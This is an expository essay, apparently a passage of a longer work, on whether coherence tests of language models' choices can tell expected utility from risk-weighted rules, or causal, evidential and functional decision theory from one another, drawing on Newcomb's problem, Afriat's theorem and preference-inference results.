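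Unlike with S, M, R and T, no change to the utilities can make expected utility fit the risk-weighted chooser's preferences here. With u($0) = 0, preferring A to B requires 0.11 × u($1M) to exceed 0.10 × u($5M), and preferring D to C requires the opposite. Yet both choosers' preferences are complete and transitive. The expected-utility maximizer ranks the options B, A, D, C and the risk-weighted chooser ranks them A, B, D, C, so a cycle count of zero is consistent with either rule.

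Even this test depends on how we describe the outcomes. A review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three responses to the Allais choices. We can reject expected utility, call the choices irrational, or redescribe the outcomes so that the choices fit expected utility. For example, if getting nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than simply getting nothing, we could give it a utility of −5. B is then worth 1.04 − 0.05 = 0.99, less than the sure million, and D is still better than C, so expected utility now recommends A and D.

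Buchak rejects this response, but her own theory also depends on how outcomes are described. Suppose a "sure" prize with a utility of 1 leads, at even odds, to a life worth 0.5 or a life worth 1.5. Its expected utility is still 1, but its value under her theory, with r(p) = p², falls to 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75. In *Replies to Commentators* (2017), Buchak defends her treatment of the Allais choices against Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg. Anyone who runs the Allais test on a language model has to decide what counts as an outcome for the model before using its answers as evidence for one rule over the other.

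### What an exact test can settle

The S, M, R, T example concerns a handful of choices. Afriat's theorem describes in general what a finite set of choices can show about utility maximization. Andrews states it for purchases. Suppose someone buys a bundle of goods x_t at prices p_t on occasion t, and write p_t · x for the cost of a bundle x at those prices. If she could also have afforded x_s, so that p_t · x_s ≤ p_t · x_t, then her purchase reveals that she likes x_t at least as much as x_s.

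The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference rules out contradictions among these comparisons. If a chain of them leads from x_t to x_s, then x_t must cost at least as much as x_s at the prices on occasion s. Otherwise she bought x_s when she could have had x_t for less. According to Afriat's theorem, the following three statements are equivalent:

1. The purchases satisfy the axiom.
2. There are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t such that u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t p_t · (x_s − x_t) for every pair of occasions.
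3. Some continuous utility function, under which more is better and extra units never become more valuable, gives each purchase the highest value she could afford.

The number u_t is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and λ_t is the value of an extra dollar on that occasion.

Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves $2 on Monday, and a shopper spends $10 on six apples and two loaves. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she spends $10 on two apples and six loaves. Each basket would have cost $14 on the other day, more than she spent, so her purchases satisfy the axiom. The inequalities become u₂ − u₁ ≤ 4λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ 4λ₂. With both λs equal to 1, they hold for u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 2, and also for u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 1. Her purchases therefore fit both a utility function that ranks Tuesday's basket higher and one that ranks Monday's higher.

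Afriat's test is exact, so no other analysis of the two purchases could show that the shopper is inconsistent or tell us which basket she prefers. We could learn her preference only from a new choice. If apples and loaves both cost $1 on Wednesday and she has $8, she can afford either basket, and buying one would show that she likes it at least as much as the other.

The same limit applies to risk. If the apples become tickets that pay $1 when a coin lands heads, and the loaves become tickets that pay $1 when it lands tails, a bundle is a gamble. The risk-weighted chooser with r(p) = p² values it at three-quarters of the smaller payoff plus a quarter of the larger. This is the kind of utility function that Afriat's theorem describes, so she passes the test perfectly without maximizing expected utility.

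Language models have done very well on tests of this sort. Andrews cites work by Chen and colleagues (2023), who gave GPT-3.5 budgets to allocate in four domains, including risk. Its average score on the critical cost efficiency index, which has a maximum of 1, was above 0.997 in every domain. The tasks had only two goods and relatively few budgets, which makes contradictions harder to detect. But even a perfect score would have been compatible with more than one rule for weighing risk.

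Andrews also describes a stricter test by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. It checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function for money can explain how someone divides a budget among tickets that pay in different states of the world. As of August 2026, Andrews had found no published work applying such a test to language models. He notes that expected utility may also be too narrow a standard of rationality, because it excludes a preference for known odds over unknown ones. A model that passed the test could still follow either causal or evidential decision theory.

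### Beliefs on another scale

Even choices that satisfy every axiom of expected utility can be described in another way. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, Zynda (2000) argues that such preferences fit both probabilities and degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we simply assume the expected-utility framework.

Suppose a chooser holds beliefs on a scale from 1 for impossible to 10 for certain, so that a probability p becomes 1 + 9p. Her beliefs are not probabilities, because for a fair coin she gives heads 5.5 and tails 5.5, which add up to 11, but gives "heads or tails" only 10. To evaluate a gamble, she subtracts 1 from each belief, multiplies by the utility of the payoff, and adds up the results. With dollars as utility, S scores 360, M 405 and R 450. Her scores are always nine times the expected utility, so she makes the same choices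 as an expected-utility maximizer among all possible gambles.

The two descriptions may be the same psychological model in different notation. The draft paper *Realism and representations in decision theory* builds on Zynda's example and proposes a way to tell when two representations are different models and when they differ only in notation. Using a scale from 1 to 10 looks like a change of notation, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. This distinction hardly matters for the question of consolidation, because the chooser applies a single procedure on either description. Zynda's argument does more to weaken the inference from "these choices fit expected utility" to "this network stores probabilities and multiplies them by utilities".

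### What the lottery results exclude

The case for expected utility in language models draws on choices involving lotteries as well as choices between sure outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues measured the gap between U(L), the utility that a model's choices imply for a lottery L, and E[U], the lottery's expected utility. Some lotteries stated the odds, such as a 50 percent chance of $100 and a 50 percent chance of $0. Others left the model to infer the odds, such as a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election, which the team compared with victories by individual candidates. For both kinds, the average gap was smaller in models with higher MMLU accuracy, with a correlation of −0.68 for the lotteries without stated odds.

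This is evidence against some of the alternatives. Suppose two prizes have utilities of 0 and 1, so a coin flip between them has an expected utility of 0.5. A worst-case chooser values the flip at 0, which is a gap of 0.5 from the expected utility. The risk-weighted chooser with r(p) = p² values it at 0.25, a gap of 0.25. If a model's gaps are much smaller than these when the prizes are far apart in utility, neither description fits it. A model that ignored probabilities would not show small gaps across lotteries with different odds either.

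But the gap is an average of absolute errors, so very different errors can produce the same gap. Suppose one model values every lottery 0.05 below its expected utility, while another values half of them 0.05 too high and half 0.05 too low. Both have a gap of 0.05, but only the first looks averse to risk. An average can also hide large errors on a few lotteries. Suppose a model is exact on 95 of 100 lotteries and off by 0.2 on the other five, which are all close to certainty, like those in the Allais choice between A and B. Its gap would be only 0.01.

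The size of the gap also depends on the lotteries. When the prizes have similar utilities, even a strong aversion to risk produces only a small gap. With r(p) = p² and prizes 0.1 apart, the gap on a coin flip is just 0.025. Coin flips also test only how the chooser treats a 50 percent chance. Someone who counted a 10 percent chance as 20 percent and a 90 percent chance as 80 percent, but counted 50 percent as 50 percent, would show no gap on them.

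If the text doesn't state the odds, a model's mistaken beliefs about them can look like an attitude to risk. Suppose a model values an uncertain event at 0.25, on a scale from 0 for the bad result to 1 for the good one. It might think the good result has a 25 percent chance and maximize expected utility. Or it might think the chance is 50 percent and weight it by r(p) = p², which also gives 0.25. Echenique and Saito's test addresses this problem by looking for beliefs and utilities that explain many choices at once.

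The comparison also depends on the distances between utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues infer from choice frequencies by assuming that utilities vary randomly according to a normal distribution. If the variation follows a different distribution, some of the inferred distances will be too large or too small. The shrinking gaps therefore support the narrower claim that larger models' lottery choices are closer on average to expected utility. Risk-weighted rules with an r close to a straight line also fit that claim.

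### Discounting and changes of plan

Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models weigh immediate payments against later ones. They had each model choose between $1,000 now and another sum after 1 to 60 months, and estimated the later sum that the model valued equally. If a model treats $2,000 in ten months as equal to $1,000 now, its discount factor for ten months is 0.5.

They fitted two kinds of curve to these factors. Exponential discounting multiplies value by the same fraction δ every month, giving δⁿ after n months. Hyperbolic discounting gives 1/(1 + kn), which falls quickly at first and then levels off. They left out models whose answers produced no consistent curve. Among the rest, the hyperbolic curve fitted better as MMLU accuracy rose, and the exponential curve fitted worse. GPT-4o's choices followed a hyperbolic curve closely.

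Hyperbolic discounters can reverse their plans. Suppose a chooser with k = 0.1 per month can have either $1,000 in five years or $1,500 in six. Today the $1,000 is worth 1,000/7 = $143 to her and the $1,500 is worth 1,500/8.2 = $183, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. After five years, she can have the $1,000 immediately and the $1,500 is worth only 1,500/2.2 = $682 to her, so she takes the $1,000. Her preference changes when the earlier payment is 14 months away. An exponential discounter never reverses her plan like this, because a year's delay reduces value by the same fraction whenever it begins.

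On any given day, a hyperbolic discounter's choices are transitive and a utility function fits them. If larger models do discount hyperbolically, their choices are becoming more regular, but not more coherent from one time to another. But the experiment's questions each compared a delayed payment with money now, so it didn't show any model abandoning an earlier plan.

An expected-utility maximizer who never reverses her choice can produce a similar curve. Suppose she discounts later payments only because the payer might default, and she doesn't know the monthly risk of default. Her discount curve is an average of several exponential curves, and it levels off because a distant payment is likely to arrive only if the payer is reliable. But each month without a default is evidence that the payer is reliable, so she becomes more patient and keeps to her plan. To distinguish her from the hyperbolic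 discounter, a tester would have to repeat the offer as the earlier payment came closer.

### A direct test of the axioms

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested small open-weight models, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, on all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering complied with the axioms more often than models that didn't. When given no instruction about what to aim for in later tests of risky choice, the reasoning models made choices close to those that maximize expected value.

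The tests of continuity and independence are weaker than they sound. In both, the prompt told the model that its goal was to maximize its monetary gain, so a high score may show only that the model can follow an assigned goal. For continuity, the model chose between $20 for sure and a gamble paying $30 with probability p and otherwise $10, as p rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five percentage points. It passed if it switched between the two options only once. Someone who judges each gamble by its worst possible outcome would switch once, at 100 percent, and pass. But their preferences violate continuity, because they don't consider any mixture of $30 and $10 exactly as good as $20. Andrews points out that continuity conditions have no content for finite collections of options.

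In the example that Tak and colleagues give for independence, one gamble pays $30 with a 67 percent chance and otherwise $10, while the other pays $20 with the same chance and otherwise $10. The $30 gamble is at least as good whatever happens. A chooser with r(p) = p² values the $30 gamble at about $18.98 and the other at $14.49, so she also chooses correctly, although she would violate independence in the Allais choices. Such questions can reveal careless mistakes but cannot distinguish expected utility from risk-weighted utility.

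The tests of risky choice used gambles with a single prize. In this format, different combinations of values and risk rule can produce the same choices as expected value. The models' written reasoning doesn't establish which combination they use. For example, when Qwen3-8B had to choose between receiving $20 and $30, it reasoned that it had no preferences and should answer "Indifferent", but then answered that it preferred the $30.

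Most of the models stopped looking like simple maximizers of expected value when the odds were unknown. Tak and colleagues offered the models a prize for drawing a red ball from either an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or an urn of 50 balls in an unknown mix. Most models nearly always chose the urn with known odds. This is usually called ambiguity aversion, and one rule that produces it judges each option by its expected utility under the worst plausible probabilities. But a model that thought red and black equally likely in both urns could pick the known urn every time to break a tie, and a model that expected fewer red balls in the unknown urn would pick the known one to maximize expected utility. To show that it follows a rule other than maximizing expected utility, a model would have to keep choosing the known urn both when black wins and when the unknown urn pays slightly more.

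Tak and colleagues also prompted the models to express emotions. When told to express fear, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled, even when the gamble's expected value was 15 percent higher than the sure sum. Prompts for fear, anger, joy and sadness lowered its compliance with the axioms only modestly on average. Two of the four axiom tests included an instruction to maximize money, which may have kept the scores up. Still, with its weights unchanged, the model went from following expected dollar value almost perfectly to refusing almost every gamble, with little sign of the change in its axiom scores.

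## Can coherent choices tell causal from evidential decision theory?

A model that maximized expected utility exactly would still need probabilities for the outcomes of each act, and causal, evidential and functional decision theory differ on which probabilities to use. Two choosers with the same values and the same attitude to risk can therefore choose differently, but only in special situations, which the coherence tests described so far do not include.

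### Three ways to imagine an act

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write all three theories as versions of one formula:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o)

The sum is over the possible outcomes o. U(o) is the utility of o, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability of o in an imagined situation where the chooser does a. The theories differ only in how the chooser should imagine that situation.

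Evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965, uses the conditional probability P(o | a), which is how likely the chooser would consider outcome o if she learned that she had done act a. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about. The version in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1981) uses the probability of the statement that if she were to do a, o would happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidential quantity measures how good the news of the act would be, while the causal one measures how well the act would serve the chooser's goals.

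An example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows the difference. A sensible person can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1, we may suspect she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she were to take the $1 with everything else as it is, she would end up with $99 less than if she had taken the $100.

Functional decision theory treats the decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The chooser imagines that this function has a different output, and changes everything else that depends on that output. Two working calculators will both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, an accurate model of the chooser's reasoning produces the same decision she does, so when she imagines deciding differently, she also imagines a different prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that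 they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about a function having an output it does not have. They also leave open how a chooser could work out which things depend on her decision function.

### Why ordinary comparisons don't separate the theories

If a chooser can have either a kayak or a bicycle for certain, each act leads to its outcome with probability 1, however she imagines the act. The formula then reduces to U(kayak) for one act and U(bicycle) for the other, so all three theories recommend whichever she values more. For a bet on a fair coin, the probability of heads is one half whether she learns that she took the bet, supposes that she were to take it, or imagines her decision function recommending it.

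The theories can also agree when the act changes the odds. Suppose a student values passing an exam at 100 and the effort of studying at −10, and studying raises her chance of passing from 40 to 90 percent. Studying has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 and not studying has one of 40, so all three theories recommend studying. If the pass rates differed only because able students are more likely to study, causal theory would recommend not studying, while a simple evidential calculation would still favor studying.

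Yudkowsky and Soares say that the three theories agree whenever the act causes all its correlations with the rest of the world, leaving aside the act's dependence on the chooser's decision function. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calls a problem "Newcomblike" when the act provides evidence about the world beyond its causal effect.

Causal and evidential decision theory predict the same answer to every comparison that Mazeika and colleagues used, because none of the comparisons is Newcomblike. A model's answer about whether it prefers a kayak or a fall in global poverty is no evidence about anything else that matters to the comparison. Likewise, its answers about lotteries are no evidence about how a coin will land or who will win an election. A researcher who starts out thinking that a model is equally likely to follow either theory should therefore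 still think so after all 124,750 pairs. Horwich makes a similar point about people, arguing that our intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute between the two theories.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the chooser to leave the transparent box, which holds $1,000. There are four possible payoffs.

| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
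|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

With a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, the evidential theorist values one box at $990,000 and both boxes at $11,000. The causal theorist gives the million the same probability whichever act she considers, so she always values both boxes at $1,000 more than one. The functional theorist gets the same figures as the evidential theorist and also takes one box, but for a different reason. She holds that the prediction depends on the same function as her act, so she cannot coherently vary one and hold the other fixed. She does not treat her act as evidence about a box that is already full or empty, as the evidential theorist does.

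Each theory produces a coherent ranking here. Suppose the chooser can also walk away from the boxes with $20,000. The evidential and functional theorists rank taking one box first, walking away second and taking both boxes last. A causal theorist who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the million is there values walking away at $20,000, taking both boxes at $11,000 and taking one box at $10,000, so she ranks taking one box last. The two rankings differ, but neither contains a cycle.

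Like the rules for weighing risk, all three theories value each option separately, using only probabilities and utilities, so choosers who follow them would get perfect scores on tests of transitivity and framing invariance. The values a causal theorist assigns can change as she becomes surer of what she will do, since that affects p, but at any moment they form a single ranking.

A chooser's answer to Newcomb's problem also depends on her beliefs. If the predictor is right with probability q, one box has the higher evidential value when

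q × $1,000,000 > (1 − q) × $1,001,000 + q × $1,000

which holds when q is above 0.5005. An evidential theorist who thinks the predictor is guessing will take both boxes, just as a causal theorist does.

An evidential chooser may take both boxes even if she trusts the predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument for this by Ellery Eells, known as the tickle defense. The chooser's beliefs and desires lead both to her choice and to the prediction. If she already knows them through introspection, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. The probability that the million is there is then the same whichever act she considers, so evidential theory recommends both boxes. Critics reply that a chooser may not know her own motives or how they lead to her choice.

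### A letter about termites

One-boxing doesn't separate evidential from functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a blackmail problem that does. A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts what she would do if she received a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if the house has no termites and she will pay, or if it has termites and she will refuse. She receives the letter and must decide whether to pay.

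The evidential theorist pays because, given that the letter has arrived, paying means there are no termites and she loses $1,000, while refusing means there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. The causal theorist refuses because paying costs $1,000 and cannot remove termites.

The functional theorist also refuses, but she compares what would happen if her decision function recommended paying with what would happen if it recommended refusing. Suppose her house has a one in a hundred chance of termites, whatever her function recommends. If it recommends paying, she gets the letter whenever her house is free of termites, and her expected loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990. If it recommends refusing, she gets the letter only when she has termites, and her expected loss is $10,000.

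Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the evidential theorist pays here even if she knows her own mind perfectly, so the tickle defense does not change her answer. An evidential theorist who accepts the defense would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem but still pay in this one.

| Chooser | Newcomb's problem | Termite letter |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Both boxes | Refuses |
| Evidential | One box | Pays |
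| Evidential, with the tickle defense | Both boxes | Pays |
| Functional | One box | Refuses |

The four rows cover every possible pair of answers, so any model that answers both questions will match one row, even if it answers at random. Given assumptions about what the model believes, two answers are therefore enough to rule out some theories, but not to show that the model follows the one that remains.

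### What the representation theorems leave open

The axioms of coherent preference do not lead to only one of these theories, so a model that satisfies them need not follow one in particular. Jeffrey based his evidential theory on a representation theorem by Ethan Bolker. Causal theorists had to adapt theorems designed for other purposes until Joyce (1999) proved one that supports both theories, in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*.

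Joyce's theorem starts from two rankings. One ranks how much the chooser would like various things to be true, and the other ranks how likely she thinks they are. Both include comparisons across different suppositions. For example, she might consider a full box more likely supposing she takes one box than supposing she takes both. If the rankings satisfy seven axioms, including transitivity and completeness, then exactly one set of probabilities and one utility scale reproduce them, apart from the choice of the scale's zero and unit.

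These axioms leave open what it means to suppose an act. Joyce gets evidential decision theory by adding a condition that makes supposing an act work like learning that one has done it. He leaves room for other conditions that would give causal decision theory by making supposition follow the chooser's beliefs about causes. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential chooser considers a full box more likely if she supposes she takes one box than if she supposes she takes both, while a causal chooser considers it equally likely either way. Both choosers can satisfy all seven axioms. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the theorem also covers functional decision theory, with a further set of conditions.

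Joyce concludes that causal and evidential theorists agree about how to value prospects but disagree about the standpoint from which to evaluate acts. A forced-choice test collects a model's preferences between outcomes, but not its rankings of what is more likely supposing it performs a given act. The test therefore lacks the information on which the theories differ.

A tester would also need to know the model's causal beliefs, since someone who believes that her choice affects what was put in the box earlier can take one box for causal reasons. Halpern and Piermont's *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making* shows that preferences over interventions (acts that set a variable to a chosen value) can reveal a chooser's causal judgments if the preferences satisfy certain axioms.

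### Why a famous puzzle is weak evidence

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, and philosophers have written about it ever since. A language model's training text probably contains the puzzle many times, along with the standard arguments for each answer. The model could reproduce one of those answers and its justification without applying the same reasoning to anything else.

Suppose an evidential model would always take one box, and a model with no general rule would do so 70 percent of the time because it had memorized that answer. Seeing a model take one box raises the odds that it is evidential by a factor of only 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Asking again in slightly different words adds little evidence, because the same memory would produce the same answer.

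An unfamiliar case with the same structure is more informative. Suppose two warehouses run copies of the same program, and each copy aims only to maximize its own warehouse's savings. Each warehouse has a spare part that would save it $1,000 or save the other warehouse $1,000,000. The copies must decide simultaneously, without communicating, whether to keep the part or send it. Each warehouse saves $1,000,000 if both send and $1,000 if both keep. If only one sends, its warehouse saves nothing and the other saves $1,001,000.

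These are the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, with the other copy's choice in place of the prediction. If the copies choose alike 99 percent of the time, the evidential value is $990,000 for sending the part and $11,000 for keeping it, but keeping it is causally better by $1,000 whatever the other copy does. The story is a version of the prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, which David Lewis showed in 1979 has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. A model might still recognize the dilemma, or it might send the part because it values the other warehouse's savings. Replacing the copy with an unrelated program would help to check for such generosity, because a generous model would still send the part, while one following evidential or functional decision theory would keep it.

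People's intuitions do not always follow a problem's structure either. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it foresees that the chooser, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 in the first. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in a desert and meets a driver who is very good at detecting lies. The driver will take him to the city only if he will pay her $1,000 once he arrives. In both cases, someone has already received a benefit worth $1,000,000 because a predictor foresaw that they would give up $1,000. Yet many people think that the hitchhiker should pay and that the chooser in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes.

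If money and survival are all that matter, each of the three theories gives the same advice in both stories. Causal and evidential theory advise keeping the $1,000, since the benefit is already secure, and functional theory advises giving it up. A model that paid the driver but took both boxes would not be following any of them consistently, unless it also valued gratitude or keeping promises. Its answer to the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem would not have revealed this.

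### What trial and error teaches

A system can also learn to choose as one of these theories recommends without representing causes, evidence or decision functions. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied this mathematically for value-based reinforcement learning. A value-based learner estimates the reward that follows each act, updates its estimates with experience, and mostly takes the act with the highest estimate. Its policy is the set of probabilities with which it takes each act.

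Bell and colleagues studied environments in which rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its action. Their motivating example is a self-driving car. Careful driving may be better than aggressive driving on any particular day, but other drivers may cut in front of a car if they know it always drives carefully.

Their version of Newcomb's problem uses small numbers. Let x be the probability with which the policy takes one box. The opaque box contains 10 with probability x, and the transparent box always contains 5. One box therefore pays 10x on average, and both boxes pay 10x + 5. Averaged over its own choices, the policy earns

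x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x

The best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But if a learner following that policy occasionally tries both boxes, it earns 15 on those tries, so its estimate for both boxes will rise above its estimate for one, and it will switch. Once it always takes both boxes, it earns only 5, but trying one box then earns 0, so it has no reason to switch back.

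A policy is ratifiable if every act it takes has the highest expected reward given that the learner follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can only settle on a ratifiable policy. The proof assumes that the learner eventually almost always takes the act with the highest estimated reward and that its estimates become accurate. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes. A learner that settles on a policy therefore makes the choice causal theory recommends, although it only keeps a running estimate of each act's reward.

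Small changes to the set-up produce different behavior:

- If the predictor foresees the act itself with fixed accuracy, and the learner cannot randomize unpredictably, the problem becomes an ordinary one in which reward depends only on the act. With the usual prizes, one box pays $990,000 on average and both boxes pay $11,000, so the same kind of learner will come to take one box.
- If the learner stops trying both boxes, it may never discover that they pay more, so it can settle on one box even in the original set-up.
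- If the learner estimates the value of whole policies instead of single acts, it compares 10 with 5 and learns to take one box. Bell and colleagues note that earlier work on such learners found that they converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility.

*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports experiments in which basic reinforcement learners facing versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma learned the acts that maximize expected utility. It also found that the agents' decisions depended most on what the designers reward and how.

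In a problem called Death in Damascus, a traveler can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death waits in whichever city he expects the traveler to choose. If a policy stays with probability s, staying has an expected value of 10(1 − s) and fleeing has an expected value of 10s, so the only ratifiable policy is to stay half the time. A learner that takes the act with the highest estimated value, except in increasingly rare random trials, never mixes the two evenly. Bell and colleagues show that it cannot converge on any policy if it keeps exploring.

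A trained system's two-boxing therefore does not show that it follows causal decision theory in general. The choice may reflect how the predictor worked during training, how much the learner explored, or whether it assigned values to acts or to policies. A learner that stores separate estimates for each situation also has nothing to apply to a new one, so it could take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and have no tendency either way in the warehouse case.

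Bell and colleagues' theorem does not directly predict what language models will do. Developers train these models mainly to predict text, and then often adjust the models' policies directly instead of having them learn a value for each act. Bell and colleagues leave such policy-gradient methods to future work.

Training by an overseer's scores, which is common for chat models, adds another complication. Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that tries to maximize the score an overseer gives it, and distinguishes the decision theory the agent uses to pursue a high score from the one the overseer uses to compute it. For example, suppose the overseer sees which boxes the agent takes but not what is inside, and scores each act by its evidential expected utility. Taking one box then earns a higher score than taking both. Because the act causes the score, even an agent that reasons causally about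 its score will take one box.

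## Can choices be coherent when no single rule produces them?

The rules for weighing risk and the three theories of how to evaluate an act are all general procedures that a chooser could apply to any decision. A network could also score high on consistency without having such a procedure.

### Three systems that could score perfectly

The simplest such system stores a list of the 500 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues, ranked from worst to best. When a question offers two of them, it returns the higher-ranked one. Its choices contain no cycles and don't depend on the order in which the options are presented. In a thin sense it follows one rule, "pick whichever outcome is higher on the list". But it uses no beliefs, and it cannot evaluate a lottery or an outcome missing from the list. People who expect consolidation have a more general rule in mind.

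Another system has separate habits for different kinds of question. Suppose it has three:

- Between two outcomes about health, it picks the one that saves more lives.
- Between two outcomes about money, it picks the larger sum.
- Between health and money, it picks health.

If every outcome on the test concerns only health or only money, these habits produce a perfect ranking, with the health outcomes on top. Adding an outcome that concerns both can create a cycle. Suppose surgeons save two patients in outcome H, a charity receives $50 million in P, and in M surgeons save three patients and a charity receives $10 million. The system prefers H to P because it ranks health above money, and M to H because M saves more lives. Two habits apply to P and M, and if the habit of preferring more money prevails, the system prefers P to M, which completes the cycle. The original test would not have revealed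 this because it had no outcomes that concerned both health and money.

A third system predicts which answer most people would call better, and gives that answer. Developers train language models to predict human writing, so the models already have much of the ability needed. Majority preferences can form cycles, as Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. If a third of people rank three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. But if more than half of people share one ranking, majority preferences always match it, and the predictor gets a perfect coherence score.

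Giving the answer most people would give is also a single procedure, but it would copy whatever mixture of decision rules people use. For example, it would give the popular answers to Parfit's hitchhiker and Newcomb's problem, and none of the three theories supports both answers when only money and survival matter.

### Several orderings that look like one

A system can even switch between rankings and still produce majority choices without cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* fits a model of this kind to seven open-weight language models. In the fitted model, each answer comes from one of up to five orderings, drawn at random with fixed probabilities. The language models chose which of two jokes is funnier, whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life.

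The same analysis of human answers to the self-driving car dilemmas found three orderings, with weights of 59, 26 and 15 percent. The first favors children and pregnant women, and the second favors law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Suppose a language model drew its answers from these orderings with the same weights and followed each without error. With enough repetitions, its majority choice in every pair would match the first ordering. Its cycle rate would be zero and a utility function would predict all its majority choices, although 41 percent of its answers would come from the other two orderings.

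In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, a single ordering accounted for practically all the answers. For Google's Gemma models, the number of orderings depended on the task. On the car dilemmas, the newer, larger Gemma 4 31B looks more unified than Gemma 3 12B, with one ordering rather than the equivalent of about two equally weighted ones. On the jokes it looks less unified, with about three orderings rather than one.

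Gemma 4 31B's single moral ordering resembles the main human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68. This resemblance would arise if the model were predicting majority opinion, but also if it had values similar to most people's.

The mixture usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering. The mixture describes the answers but not the computation behind them, and it can't fully distinguish several orderings from errors that affect related items together. Some of the orderings clearly reflect confusion instead of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ordering of cities by population puts Denver 41st out of 50, while two others put it third.

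### Many planners and rewards for one policy

The three systems are examples of a more general problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) studied what an observer can infer from a person's behavior without knowing how rational the person is. They describe the behavior as a policy π, which specifies an act for every situation. They represent the person by a reward function R, which gives a number to each act in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

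Applied to a language model, the reward function corresponds to what the model values and the planner to its decision rule. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them, because a planner can simply return that policy whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that fit every policy:

| Planner | Reward function | Why it produces the policy |
|---|---|---|
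| Greedy: takes the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each act in the policy, 0 for every other act | The acts in the policy have the highest reward |
| Anti-greedy: takes the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each act in the policy, 0 for every other act | The acts in the policy have the lowest reward |
| Indifferent: returns the policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The planner ignores the reward |

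If a model picks the kayak over the bicycle, it may be pursuing a reward for picking the kayak, trying to score as low as possible on some other reward, or looking up the answer in a table. Asking more questions would not settle which, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, which is far more than any test of a language model reveals.

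When two theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They argue in three steps that preferring the simpler theory does not help.

1. Take the simplest pair (p, R) that fits the policy. Applying p to R produces the policy, so a program for the pair needs only a little more code to become a program for the policy.
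2. A little more code turns the policy into any of the three pairs in the table. To build the fitted reward function, for example, the program checks whether an act belongs to the policy and returns 1 or 0.
3. Each of the three pairs is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair that fits.

The same reasoning applies to reversing a pair. If (p, R) fits the policy, so does the pair that reverses the sign of the reward and has the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, because the two reversals cancel out. They also add hardly any code, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish someone who competently pursues a goal from someone who wants the opposite and fails systematically. Armstrong and Mindermann show that versions of the result still hold when the complexity measure also counts the program's running time.

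They also argue that the pair most people would consider reasonable is more complex than the three in the table. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how much of each price reflects this bias and how much reflects what the person wants, and the policy alone doesn't contain that information. This part of the argument is a conjecture and is weaker than the rest. A reasonable pair can be complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behavior, if the behavior comes from goals and a flawed way of pursuing them. But even then, the reversed version of that pair would be almost as short.

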